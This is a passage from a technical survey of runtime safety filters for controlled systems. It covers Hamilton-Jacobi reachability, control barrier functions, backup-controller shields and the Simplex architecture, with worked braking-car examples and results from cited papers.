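*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to systems with an opponent. Both methods subtract a positive amount from the margin, which enforces the first condition by construction (up to a smoothing of the margin in Jang and Xiao's case). Training then penalises violations of the second condition. Another part of the training keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which happened when Givens and colleagues left that part out.

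Givens and colleagues tested their filter in simulation with 400 starting states per trained network. In the aircraft tests, where one aircraft tries to hit the other, every starting state was known to be safe. In the last two tests, the starting states were some distance from failure but not known to be safe. The table shows how often runs ended in a collision.

| Test | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
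|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, simple pursuer | 3 | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Two aircraft, learned pursuer | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, simple pursuer | 6 | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Two aircraft, learned pursuer | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR did best in every test. It intervened hardly more often than DeepReach, except on the quadrotor. But a perfect filter would have prevented all collisions in the first four tests. The three-variable and six-variable versions describe the same encounter in relative and absolute coordinates, respectively, so the extra collisions in the six-variable version probably come from the harder learning problem. A small classification error doesn't ensure a low collision rate. In the six-variable version, ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states,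 but up to 7.8% of runs still ended in a collision.

Training with a safety margin $\epsilon$ also protects against errors in the model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the filter assumed, the collision rate stayed about the same until the relative error in speed reached roughly $\epsilon$, then rose. However, larger margins made the safe set less accurate.

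Another practical problem is that $V$ changes whenever the obstacles move. Jang and Xiao address this with a network that reads only the obstacles near the robot, since an obstacle too far away to reach in the time considered can't affect safety. The network prepares for a new scene in at most 10 milliseconds, while DeepReach has to train for at least 10 minutes. For a simulated car that steers at constant speed, the network recovered at least 96.7% of the true safe set in nine kinds of scene, without a collision or a detected unsafe state in its safe set. It failed only in three more crowded kinds of scene. On a simulated quadrotor with ten variables, between 0.004% and 0.16% of runs ended in a collision. In dense scenes the network recovered only 79% of the states known to be safe, so it restricted the quadrotor's movement more than safety required. Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee,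 because training only encourages the second condition.

### Abrupt switching at the boundary

Even with an exact value function, the least restrictive filter can produce jittery motion that is uncomfortable for passengers and wastes energy. In most models the controls enter the equations of motion linearly, so the override that maximizes $\nabla V \cdot f$ is at the limit of what the controls allow, such as full braking or a full turn. Once the system is back inside the safe set, the original controller takes over again and may steer straight back to the edge.

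A filter that waits until the last moment to intervene can also fail if there is any delay. Suppose the car's filter checks $V$ ten times a second. At one check, the car is just over 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, so the filter lets the driver accelerate at 5 m/s². By the next check, the car is about 38 metres away at 20.5 m/s and needs 42 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at about 6.4 m/s. To prevent this, the filter would have to intervene about 4 metres earlier.

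Borquez and colleagues' blimp slightly clipped obstacles because of such delays and the grid's limited resolution. For tests on a real wheeled robot, they moved the switching threshold away from zero. The robot then drove safely through a field of obstacles, even though its main controller did not account for them.

They also tried two smoother filters. The first intervenes only when $V$ reaches 0, and then applies the control closest to the original that keeps $V$ from falling. This doesn't help the car, which can only brake fully at the edge. The blimp can both turn and climb, so its motion became smoother, but it still clipped the obstacles. The second filter limits how fast $V$ may fall even before it reaches 0, an idea from barrier functions, which the next section covers. This filter kept the blimp clear of the obstacles but took more computing time.

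### Filtering for reaching a goal

The same method can make sure that a system reaches a goal by a deadline. Let $r(x)$ be positive inside the goal region and negative outside it. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, score a run that should reach the goal within $T$ seconds and avoid failure on the way by

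$$\max_{0 \le s \le T}\ \min\Big\{\, r\big(x(s)\big),\ \min_{0 \le t \le s} l\big(x(t)\big) \Big\}.$$

The score is positive if, at some moment $s$, the system is in the goal region and its margin has been positive until then. The value function is again the score under the best control and the worst disturbance. A filter lets the original controller act while this value is positive and steers the system towards the goal when the value falls to zero.

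Borquez and colleagues tested a filter that handles only the goal, not obstacles, on a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing zone within one second. The main controller alone didn't get the rocket there in time. With filtering, the rocket reached the zone or came very close. The small misses again came from the time between checks.

The score does not depend on what happens after the system reaches the goal. If the car's goal is a line 10 metres before the wall, crossing it at 20 m/s counts as a success, although the car will then crash. To prevent this, the designer can restrict the goal to states from which the car can still stop, which here means crossing the line at 10 m/s or less.

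Hirsch and colleagues extend the score so that a run can also succeed by being in a chosen set of states at the deadline. If that set is the safe set, the task is to reach the goal in time or stay safe forever, which suits a drone that may have to abandon a landing. They prove that a single value function of this kind can represent certain tasks made of successive stages.

Jang and Xiao's method works only for avoiding failure, because its network can leave out distant obstacles but not a distant goal. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) adds simulated values to DeepReach for a spacecraft that has to dock safely. In a six-variable version, small enough to check against a grid, the network identified 81% of the states from which docking was possible, compared with 11% for ordinary DeepReach. Its false positive rate was low, but 15 times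 that of ordinary DeepReach. A false positive here is a state from which the filter would let the spacecraft continue its approach although safe docking was no longer guaranteed.

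## Correcting controls gradually with barrier functions

The least restrictive filter does not change the controller's actions until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then overrides them completely. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative exactly on a chosen set. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero.

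### The condition and its proof

Write the equations of motion as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, with the control $u$ entering linearly. Take a set of states that contains no failures and a smooth function $h$ that is negative everywhere outside it. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state of the set, some available control satisfies

$$\dot{h} = \nabla h \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

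where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The most common choice is $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, with a positive constant $\gamma$.

A system that starts with $h \ge 0$ and always obeys the condition keeps $h \ge 0$. For $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, the proof takes one line:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\gamma t}h\big) = e^{\gamma t}\big(\dot{h} + \gamma h\big) \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t}h(0) \ge 0.$$

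For any other $\alpha$, the condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$ on the boundary, where $h=0$, and Nagumo's theorem then implies that a state starting in the safe set stays there. This requires that $\nabla h$ not vanish on the boundary and that the control vary continuously with the state.

Earlier barrier methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere in the set, so the system could never get closer to the boundary than it already was. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relaxed this condition by letting $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary and only slowly near it.

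### Finding the smallest correction

Let $k(x)$ be the control that a learner, a driver or another program proposes. The filter solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h \cdot \big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

In any given state, the constraint is linear in $u$. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues report that controllers built on similar programs ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

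With one barrier and no limits on the actuators, the answer is a formula. Write $\eta = \nabla h\cdot(f+gk)+\alpha(h)$ for the slack that the proposed control leaves. If $\eta \ge 0$, the filter passes the proposal on. Otherwise it applies

$$u^* = k - \frac{\eta\, g^{\top}\nabla h}{\lVert g^{\top}\nabla h\rVert^2}.$$

### What α does to a braking car

For the car approaching a wall at distance $z$ and speed $v$, take $h = z - v^2/(2a)$, the value function from the previous section. It measures the car's spare distance, meaning what would be left in front of the wall after full braking. The condition is $-v(1+u/a) \ge -\alpha(h)$, or

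$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha(h)}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 60 metres and 20 m/s, with $a=5$ m/s², the spare distance is $60-40=20$ metres. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the driver asks to accelerate at 2 m/s², then $\eta=-18$ and the filter changes the command to $2 - (-18)(-4)/16 = -2.5$. With $\alpha(h)=2h$, the driver may accelerate at the full 5 m/s². The table gives the highest acceleration the filter allows at 20 m/s; negative numbers mean braking.

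| Distance to wall | Spare distance $h$ | $\alpha(h)=0.5h$ | $\alpha(h)=2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 5 (engine limit) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | 5 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 | 0 |
| 45 m | 5 m | −4.4 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

The function $\alpha$ sets how fast the car may use up its spare distance. It doesn't change the safe set, and at the edge of that set every $\alpha$ requires full braking. A very steep $\alpha$ makes the filter act like the least restrictive one, which intervenes only at the last moment. A very flat $\alpha$ brings the filter close to the older rule $\dot h\ge 0$, under which a moving car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

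Engineers usually tune $\alpha$ by hand and keep it fixed. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, argue that this often makes the filter too conservative for its controller. Given a valid $h$, they train the controller and the parameters of $\alpha$ together, and build the constraint into the network so that no quadratic program has to be solved during operation.

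### Finding a valid barrier when actuators are limited

At least one control the machine can produce must satisfy the barrier condition, and many natural choices of $h$ don't guarantee this. Ames, Xu and colleagues began with the rule that a car should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, which gives $h = z - 1.8v$ for a gap $z$ and speed $v$. Suppose a car reaches the boundary of this set at 22 m/s behind a car driving at a steady 10 m/s. Ignoring air resistance, it then has to brake at $(22-10)/1.8 \approx 6.7$ m/s². If it can brake at only 5 m/s², it cannot satisfy the barrier condition, and the quadratic program has no solution.

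In their cruise control simulation, the filter kept the required gap but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration, because the program did not limit the force at the wheels. They therefore derived new barriers that account for braking distance. Their lane-keeping barrier has the same form as the one for the wall. While the car drifts sideways at speed $\dot y$ towards one edge, $h$ is the remaining distance to that edge minus $\dot y^2/(2a_{\max})$, where $a_{\max}$ is the maximum sideways acceleration allowed.

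In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues describe two more general ways to find a valid $h$. The first chooses a fixed evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and sets $h$ to the smallest safety margin along the path it would produce. The second searches among polynomials and proves the required inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Some of these expressions multiply two unknowns, so the program alternates between them, holding one fixed while it solves for the other.

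Even with a valid barrier for each hazard, the conditions for two hazards can contradict each other. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear systems that determine in advance where the program always has a solution and identify conflicts that no choice of $\alpha$ can remove. A designer can also let the program violate a constraint for a penalty. Ames, Xu and colleagues relaxed only the cruising-speed constraint, so the controller sacrifices performance rather than safety. Relaxing the barrier condition itself guarantees that the program returns an answer, but that answer may be unsafe.

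Errors in the model raise a related problem. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the set, $h$ becomes negative and the condition requires $h$ to rise again, so the system returns. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the system stays within a somewhat enlarged set. But recovery requires spare control authority. The car has none, since outside the set it would need to brake harder than it can. Designing for weaker braking than the car has, as in the subsolution from the previous section, would leave some braking in reserve.

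### When the control acts only after several derivatives

The obvious barrier for the wall is the distance, $h=z$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain $u$, so the filter can't directly change it by adjusting $u$. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the constraint is unenforceable in such a case even with unlimited actuators. The control appears only in the second derivative, $\ddot z=-u$.

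The usual remedy is to build a chain of conditions. Define $\varphi = \dot h + \gamma_1 h$ and apply the barrier condition to $\varphi$ instead, so that $\dot\varphi \ge -\gamma_2\varphi$. If the system starts with both $h$ and $\varphi$ non-negative, $\varphi$ stays non-negative, which means $\dot h \ge -\gamma_1 h$, so $h$ stays non-negative too. For the car, $\varphi = \gamma_1 z - v$, and the condition becomes

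$$u \le \gamma_1\gamma_2 z - (\gamma_1+\gamma_2)v.$$

Ames and colleagues' overview uses such a chain for a two-legged robot walking on stepping stones. Keeping the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another makes it land on the stone. In simulation, the robot walked across stones with varying gaps.

The chain doesn't account for limits on the actuators. When $\varphi=0$, the car has to brake at $\gamma_1 v$ or more. If the brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s² and the car travels at up to 20 m/s, $\gamma_1$ can be at most 0.25. At 20 m/s, the car then has to be at least 80 metres from the wall, twice its stopping distance. Including the braking distance in $h$ from the start avoids this extra margin, but requires knowing the braking distance.

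### Checking the condition at intervals

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant. If $\alpha$ is steep, the delay between checks can make a barrier filter brake too late, just like the least restrictive filter. Suppose the car is 43 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the filter checks it ten times a second. With $\alpha(h)=20h$, the driver may accelerate fully, and by the next check the car has about a metre less than it needs to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s. With $\alpha(h)=2h$, the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² and has 2.4 metres to spare at the next check.

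As a rough rule, $h$ can shrink by a fraction $\gamma\Delta$ in a time step of length $\Delta$, so $\gamma$ has to stay well below $1/\Delta$. The survey *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites more exact treatments of sampling and of delays between a command and its execution.

### Robots that get stuck, circle or drift away

A filter can keep $h$ non-negative and still prevent the controller from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal on the far side of a pillar. The filter cancels the part of the robot's velocity that points into the pillar. If the robot is heading straight at the pillar's centre, the filter cancels all of its velocity, and the robot stops at the pillar.

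Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where this happens. Write $\tilde f$ for the motion under the original controller, which would reach the goal from everywhere. With the filter in place, a point $x^*$ other than the goal is a resting point exactly if

$$h(x^*) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde f(x^*) = \delta\, g g^{\top}\nabla h(x^*) \ \text{ for some } \delta < 0.$$

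All such resting points lie on the boundary of the set, and changing $\alpha$ doesn't move or remove them. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, under mild conditions, the number of resting points is odd, so there is at least one. If there is exactly one, it is a saddle point, which holds the robot only if it arrives along one path. If there are three, one is stable and traps the robot from a region of starting positions. Mestres and colleagues also give an example with a non-convex obstacle in which a stable resting point exists for every controller that would otherwise bring the robot to the goal.

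In three dimensions, the filtered system can circle an obstacle forever, again no matter which $\alpha$ is chosen. In two dimensions, a steep enough linear $\alpha$ prevents such cycles, and if the obstacle is bounded, it also keeps the state from growing without limit. But every linear system with fewer controls than state variables has some safe set where, under any controller that satisfies the constraint, part of the state grows without limit from certain starting points.

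A second 2025 paper concentrates on this kind of runaway. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, use the system

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u, \qquad \dot x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + x_3,$$

with the constraint $x_1 \ge 0$. Without a filter, their controller brings all three variables to the target values. With the filter, $x_1$ stays non-negative but $x_3$ explodes. The filter's chain of conditions keeps both $x_1$ and $2x_1+x_2$ non-negative, so their sum, $3x_1+x_2$, is never negative either. Once $x_3$ is positive, it therefore grows at least exponentially, and the only inputs that could bring it down are the ones the filter forbids. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter here.

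Their general test adapts the minimum-phase condition from control theory. A system meets the original condition if its remaining variables settle when a controller holds one output at zero. A filter only has to keep $h$ non-negative, so a system meets the new version if some non-negative amount of slack in the barrier constraint can stabilise the remaining variables. For linear systems with one control, this is possible only if those variables are stable by themselves. If $\dot x_3$ in the example contained $-x_3$ instead of $+x_3$, the filter would do no harm.

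For nonlinear systems, passing the test shows that a safe and bounded way to act exists, but an arbitrary controller behind the filter may not produce it. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary filter kept the pole within the limit, but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to stabilise the cart using the slack still let it drift with $\gamma=2$, but worked with $\gamma=10$. Keeping the system bounded can therefore require a steep $\alpha$, although sampling calls for a flatter one. The analysis also assumes unlimited inputs, and real input limits may make it impossible to stabilise the cart.

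Designing the controller with the filter in mind can prevent some of these problems. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) shows how to do this for linear systems with one linear constraint, so that the filtered system still reaches its goal from every starting point. According to the paper, a full account for nonlinear systems is an open problem.

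### Learning a barrier and proving it valid

When no one can write down a suitable $h$, a neural network can learn one. Training penalises the network for giving a failure state a non-negative value, for giving a known safe state a negative value, and for violating the barrier condition. As with learned value functions, meeting these requirements at the training points does not guarantee that they hold at the states between them.

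A proof has to cover every state in a region. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) cites the main approaches. Networks of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, are linear on each of many small pieces, so a verifier can check each piece exactly. Other verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on the network's derivatives over a whole region, and divide the region wherever the bounds are too loose to show whether the required condition holds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using a general verifier for such problems.

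If verification fails, the usual procedure is to retrain the network and check it again. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids this cycle by computing the training error over sets of states instead of single points, so the barrier is valid once training converges, without a separate check. The method handles barrier certificates, the equivalent of barrier functions for systems whose controller is already fixed, and it verified benchmarks faster than the tools FOSSIL and SynNBC. In tests with ten random initialisations, a simple network was enough for a linear system with four variables. For a system with exponential terms, the same network failed to produce a valid barrier within 10,000 rounds of training, and only a deeper network succeeded.

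Robots in changing surroundings need barriers for systems that are harder to model. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tests learned barriers on real hardware and on simulated ground robots and quadrotors. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics, the original controller and the barrier. It uses the learned dynamics to label which states are viable, and its quadratic program always enforces actuator limits but may relax the barrier conditions. It does not solve the problems of robots getting stuck in front of obstacles or of moving the method to real hardware.

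### How barrier functions relate to reachability

Inside the safe set, the settled value function $V$ from reachability analysis always allows a control with $\dot V \ge 0$. The barrier condition requires less than this, so $V$ meets it with any $\alpha$ wherever $V$ is smooth. For the car, $V$ and the barrier function are identical. Borquez and colleagues could therefore use their blimp's value function in a gradual filter.

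Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set, but this takes a lot of computation. A barrier function may describe any smaller set in which a controller can keep the system, so it can be easier to find, but the filter then keeps the system out of some safe states. A barrier function also has to be smooth, whereas the value functions from reachability analysis often have kinks.

One could try to compute a barrier directly by weighting the margin at time $t$ in the reachability problem by $e^{\gamma t}$, the same factor as in the proof above. Choi and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on forward reachability that the resulting value function can be unbounded or discontinuous. For example, if a run ends in lasting failure, the growing weight drives the value to minus infinity.

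They instead start from a set of initial states and work forwards to find the smallest region in which the controller can keep the system despite the worst disturbance. In this formulation, $\gamma$ acts as a discount factor, and the value function is bounded, continuous and unique. It can still have kinks, but Choi and colleagues prove that any smooth function that satisfies a suitable inequality version of the equation is a valid barrier for a region containing the smallest one. Their learning method trains a network to satisfy that inequality.

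## Backup controllers and checking for a way out before each action

Reachability analysis and barrier functions both require someone to describe a safe set before the system starts. This is often impossible for a machine that has many state variables and moves among obstacles nobody knew about in advance. A shield can instead check whether each proposed action leaves a way out, by simulating a trusted backup controller from the state that would follow. If the backup could still bring the system to rest or to a known safe region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

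The agent of Hans and colleagues already had a backup policy for unfamiliar states. Here the backup also determines which actions count as safe.

### The check for a braking car

Take the car from the previous sections, driving towards a wall at 20 m/s with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². The shield makes a decision every half second, and the driver asks to accelerate at 2 m/s². In half a second the car would travel

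$$20(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2)(0.5)^2 = 10.25 \text{ metres}$$

and reach 21 m/s. Full braking from that speed takes $21^2/(2\cdot 5) = 44.1$ metres, so the action needs 54.35 metres of clear road. If the wall is 60 metres away, the shield allows it. If the wall is 50 metres away, the shield applies the brakes.

At 50 metres the car is still in the safe set, since it needs only 40 metres to stop. The shield intervenes because the car would no longer be in that set half a second later. Checking the next state also avoids the mistake of the filter that checked only the current state and let the car accelerate just before the boundary.

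After three half-second steps of braking, the car is 25.6 metres from the wall and still moving at 12.5 m/s. Accelerating for another half second and then braking to a stop would now take 24.7 metres, so the driver gets control back before the car has stopped.

### Why checking one step ahead is enough

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a short proof that this check keeps a system safe forever. Let $X_{\text{safe}}$ be the states that break no rule, and $X_{\text{inv}}$ a smaller set in which the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as the states in which the car is at rest. A state is recoverable if the backup reaches $X_{\text{inv}}$ from it in fewer than $N$ steps without leaving $X_{\text{safe}}$. With $f$ for the system's dynamics and $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy, the shield follows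 the rule

$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(x) = \begin{cases} \hat\pi(x) & \text{if } f(x,\hat\pi(x)) \text{ is recoverable} \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield accepts the learned action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has checked it. If the shield rejects the action, the backup takes the first step of the path that made the current state recoverable. The next state is then either further along that path or still in $X_{\text{inv}}$, so it is also recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe.

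As in Alshiekh and colleagues' proof, the learned policy can be anything, but the shield needs correct observations and a safe start. Here that means a recoverable state, and Bastani assumes a start in $X_{\text{inv}}$. The proof also makes some assumptions of its own:

- The model predicts the motion exactly, including that of any moving obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues' abstraction only has to include every possible response.
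- The backup really does keep the system safe in $X_{\text{inv}}$, which needs a separate proof.
- The shield and the backup run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either one also removes the protection.

A simulation also checks only separate moments, so a path could clip an obstacle between two of them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes this as acceptable for most practical purposes and suggests smaller time steps or an added margin where it isn't.

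### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applied this principle to control software before shielding was used in reinforcement learning. It has a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. The proof covers only the simple controller and the decision module, so engineers can upgrade the complex controller without redoing the proof.

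In the original form of Simplex, engineers work out in advance a set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, so Simplex doesn't simulate anything during operation. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common switching rule shrinks this set by a margin and hands control to the simple controller when the system leaves the smaller set. The margin has to cover the largest change that could happen before the next check.

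For the car, suppose the top speed is 30 m/s and the engine can accelerate it at up to 5 m/s². The distance it would have left after full braking can then shrink by at most 60 metres per second. If the monitor checks every half second, the margin has to be 30 metres. At 20 m/s, the monitor takes over under this rule whenever the wall is closer than 70 metres, even if the driver is already braking gently.

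The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the condition for switching no longer holds, which can make the two controllers alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators. A latched design waits for a separate condition, such as the end of a fixed period, a particular configuration or a human's approval. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module hands back control once the system is safe and stable.

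Simplex originally protected only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* describes a version that runs the simple controller and the decision module on a dedicated chip, so a fault in the main processor can't disable them. It then has the decision module monitor the computer as well as the machine to catch malware that has infected the complex controller.

The requirement to verify the backup in advance excludes many good controllers. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification. The backup can then be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes. It proposes a path to safety, and the monitor tests it before relying on it. If a new path fails, the system follows the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues applied this to groups of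 F-16 aircraft with neural-network controllers, and proved that the aircraft never collide even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands.

### Simulating the backup after each proposed action

Bastani's model predictive shielding is the rule $\pi_{\text{shield}}$ given above. Each decision takes at most $N$ simulated steps, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the lookahead. If the computation runs out of time, the shield can treat the action as unsafe and use the backup.

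The backup combines a recovery policy, which drives the system towards a resting state, with an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. The shield simulates the recovery policy before each action, so the policy doesn't have to be proven safe in advance, and Bastani trains it by reinforcement learning. A poor recovery policy can recover from fewer states, so the shield restricts the agent more, but the system doesn't become unsafe.

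Some resting states are unstable, such as that of a pole balanced on a cart, which falls at the slightest push. For such systems, the equilibrium policy is a simple feedback controller. Bastani uses sums of squares, the technique from the previous section, to prove that this controller keeps the system safe within a small region around the resting state.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right without letting its pole tilt more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). The shield looked up to 100 steps ahead. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy never broke the limit even without a shield, and it travelled farther than the shielded policy. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A version of the shield without the recovery policy was also safe but hardly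 moved, because it couldn't leave the small region around the resting states. The formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this test, because the proof for that region assumes polynomial dynamics and Bastani used a polynomial approximation, though a very accurate one.

The original method assumes that the simulation predicts exactly one future. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) allows random disturbances with a known distribution. It surrounds the backup's planned path with a tube that should contain the real path, and estimates the tube's size from sampled runs. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

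### Planning a new way out at every step

A fixed backup can be needlessly cautious. If it only knows how to brake, the shield will stop the car in situations where a gentle turn would have been enough. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let an optimiser search for the way out instead. Their predictive safety filter takes the learner's proposed input $u_L$ and solves

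$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_L - u_0 \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S.$$

The plan must start at the present state, keep the states within the limits $X$ and the inputs within the limits $U$, and end in $S$, a terminal safe set for which the designer already has a safe controller. From such plans, the filter picks one whose first input is as close as possible to the proposal. It applies only that first input, then plans again. If a safe plan can begin with the proposal, the filter applies the proposal unchanged.

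If no new $N$-step plan exists, the rest of the previous plan still leads to $S$ in $N-1$ steps, so the filter can always find a plan of that length. If this happens repeatedly, the plans get shorter until the system reaches $S$ and the terminal controller takes over. The induction is the same as in Bastani's proof, with the last successful plan as the backup.

This argument again assumes a perfect model. To allow for errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more and more along the plan. At step $i$, the filter reduces every limit, scaled to 1, by

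$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the system back to its planned path (a smaller $\rho$ means a faster return). The filter also restricts plans to regions where the model is accurate enough. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, if the model error stays small enough with a chosen probability and a plan exists at the start, the system remains safe at all times with at least that probability. The theorem shows that a small enough error bound exists for every margin, but doesn't say what it is.

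Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter in a simulation where the learner had to learn to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set was the region within 30 degrees of hanging at low speed, where the filter could stop applying torque. They chose $\rho=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ by trial in simulation. With these values, the filter tightens the limits by 2% at the first planned step and by 38% at the twentieth and last. The learner succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

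If the model error is larger than the filter allows for, the filter may have no valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem for this case. It penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and that solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

### Cost and caution

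For the car, the three designs differ in how early and how strongly they intervene. The table assumes a speed of 20 m/s, a decision every half second and a driver who requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². It gives the acceleration each design applies, with negative numbers for braking.

| Distance to wall | Simplex with a fixed 30-metre margin | Simulated backup | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
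| 75 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 m | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 m | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 45 m | −5 | −5 | −2.4 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

For each decision, the Simplex rule requires one comparison, the simulated backup requires up to $N$ steps of arithmetic, and the predictive filter requires solving an optimisation problem. For nonlinear systems, that problem can be hard to solve in time. Wabersich and Zeilinger solved it in time for a pendulum with two state variables, but this is little evidence that it can be done for larger machines.

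A precomputed rule could be more exact than the one in the Simplex column if its margin depended on speed, but someone would have to derive it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that precomputed conditions need very little computation at runtime but become conservative when the safe region behind them is small. Designers can also combine the approaches. If they prove a larger region safe in advance, the simulation can end as soon as the backup reaches it, and shorter simulations accumulate less error.

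Simulation also makes it easier to handle changes in the surroundings. If a new obstacle appears, the shield includes it in the next simulation, whereas a precomputed safe set would have to be recomputed. For similar reasons, shields for systems with finitely many states can leave some of their computation until run time, as a later section explains.

### Systems that cannot come to rest

A car can avoid hitting a wall by braking to a stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't stop in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* suggests using a loop as the safe region instead. For example, an aeroplane can circle at constant height if the airspace is clear. At 50 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 440 metres, so the shield would have to check that this space is clear before allowing the aeroplane to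 continue.

Spacecraft have a similar option. Near a target in a circular orbit, a spacecraft with its engine off can travel around the target on an ellipse

$$x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2^2 = b^2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are its coordinates relative to the target. The closest it comes is $b$, so every such ellipse with $b$ at least as large as the required separation is safe according to the equations. In a simulated example, the shield looked once a second for a path that would bring the spacecraft onto a loop of this kind.

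Even a very small push moves the spacecraft off these exact elliptical loops, and many resting states are just as easily disturbed. The designer therefore needs a controller that brings the system back to the loop or resting state, or a proof that a wider region around it is safe.

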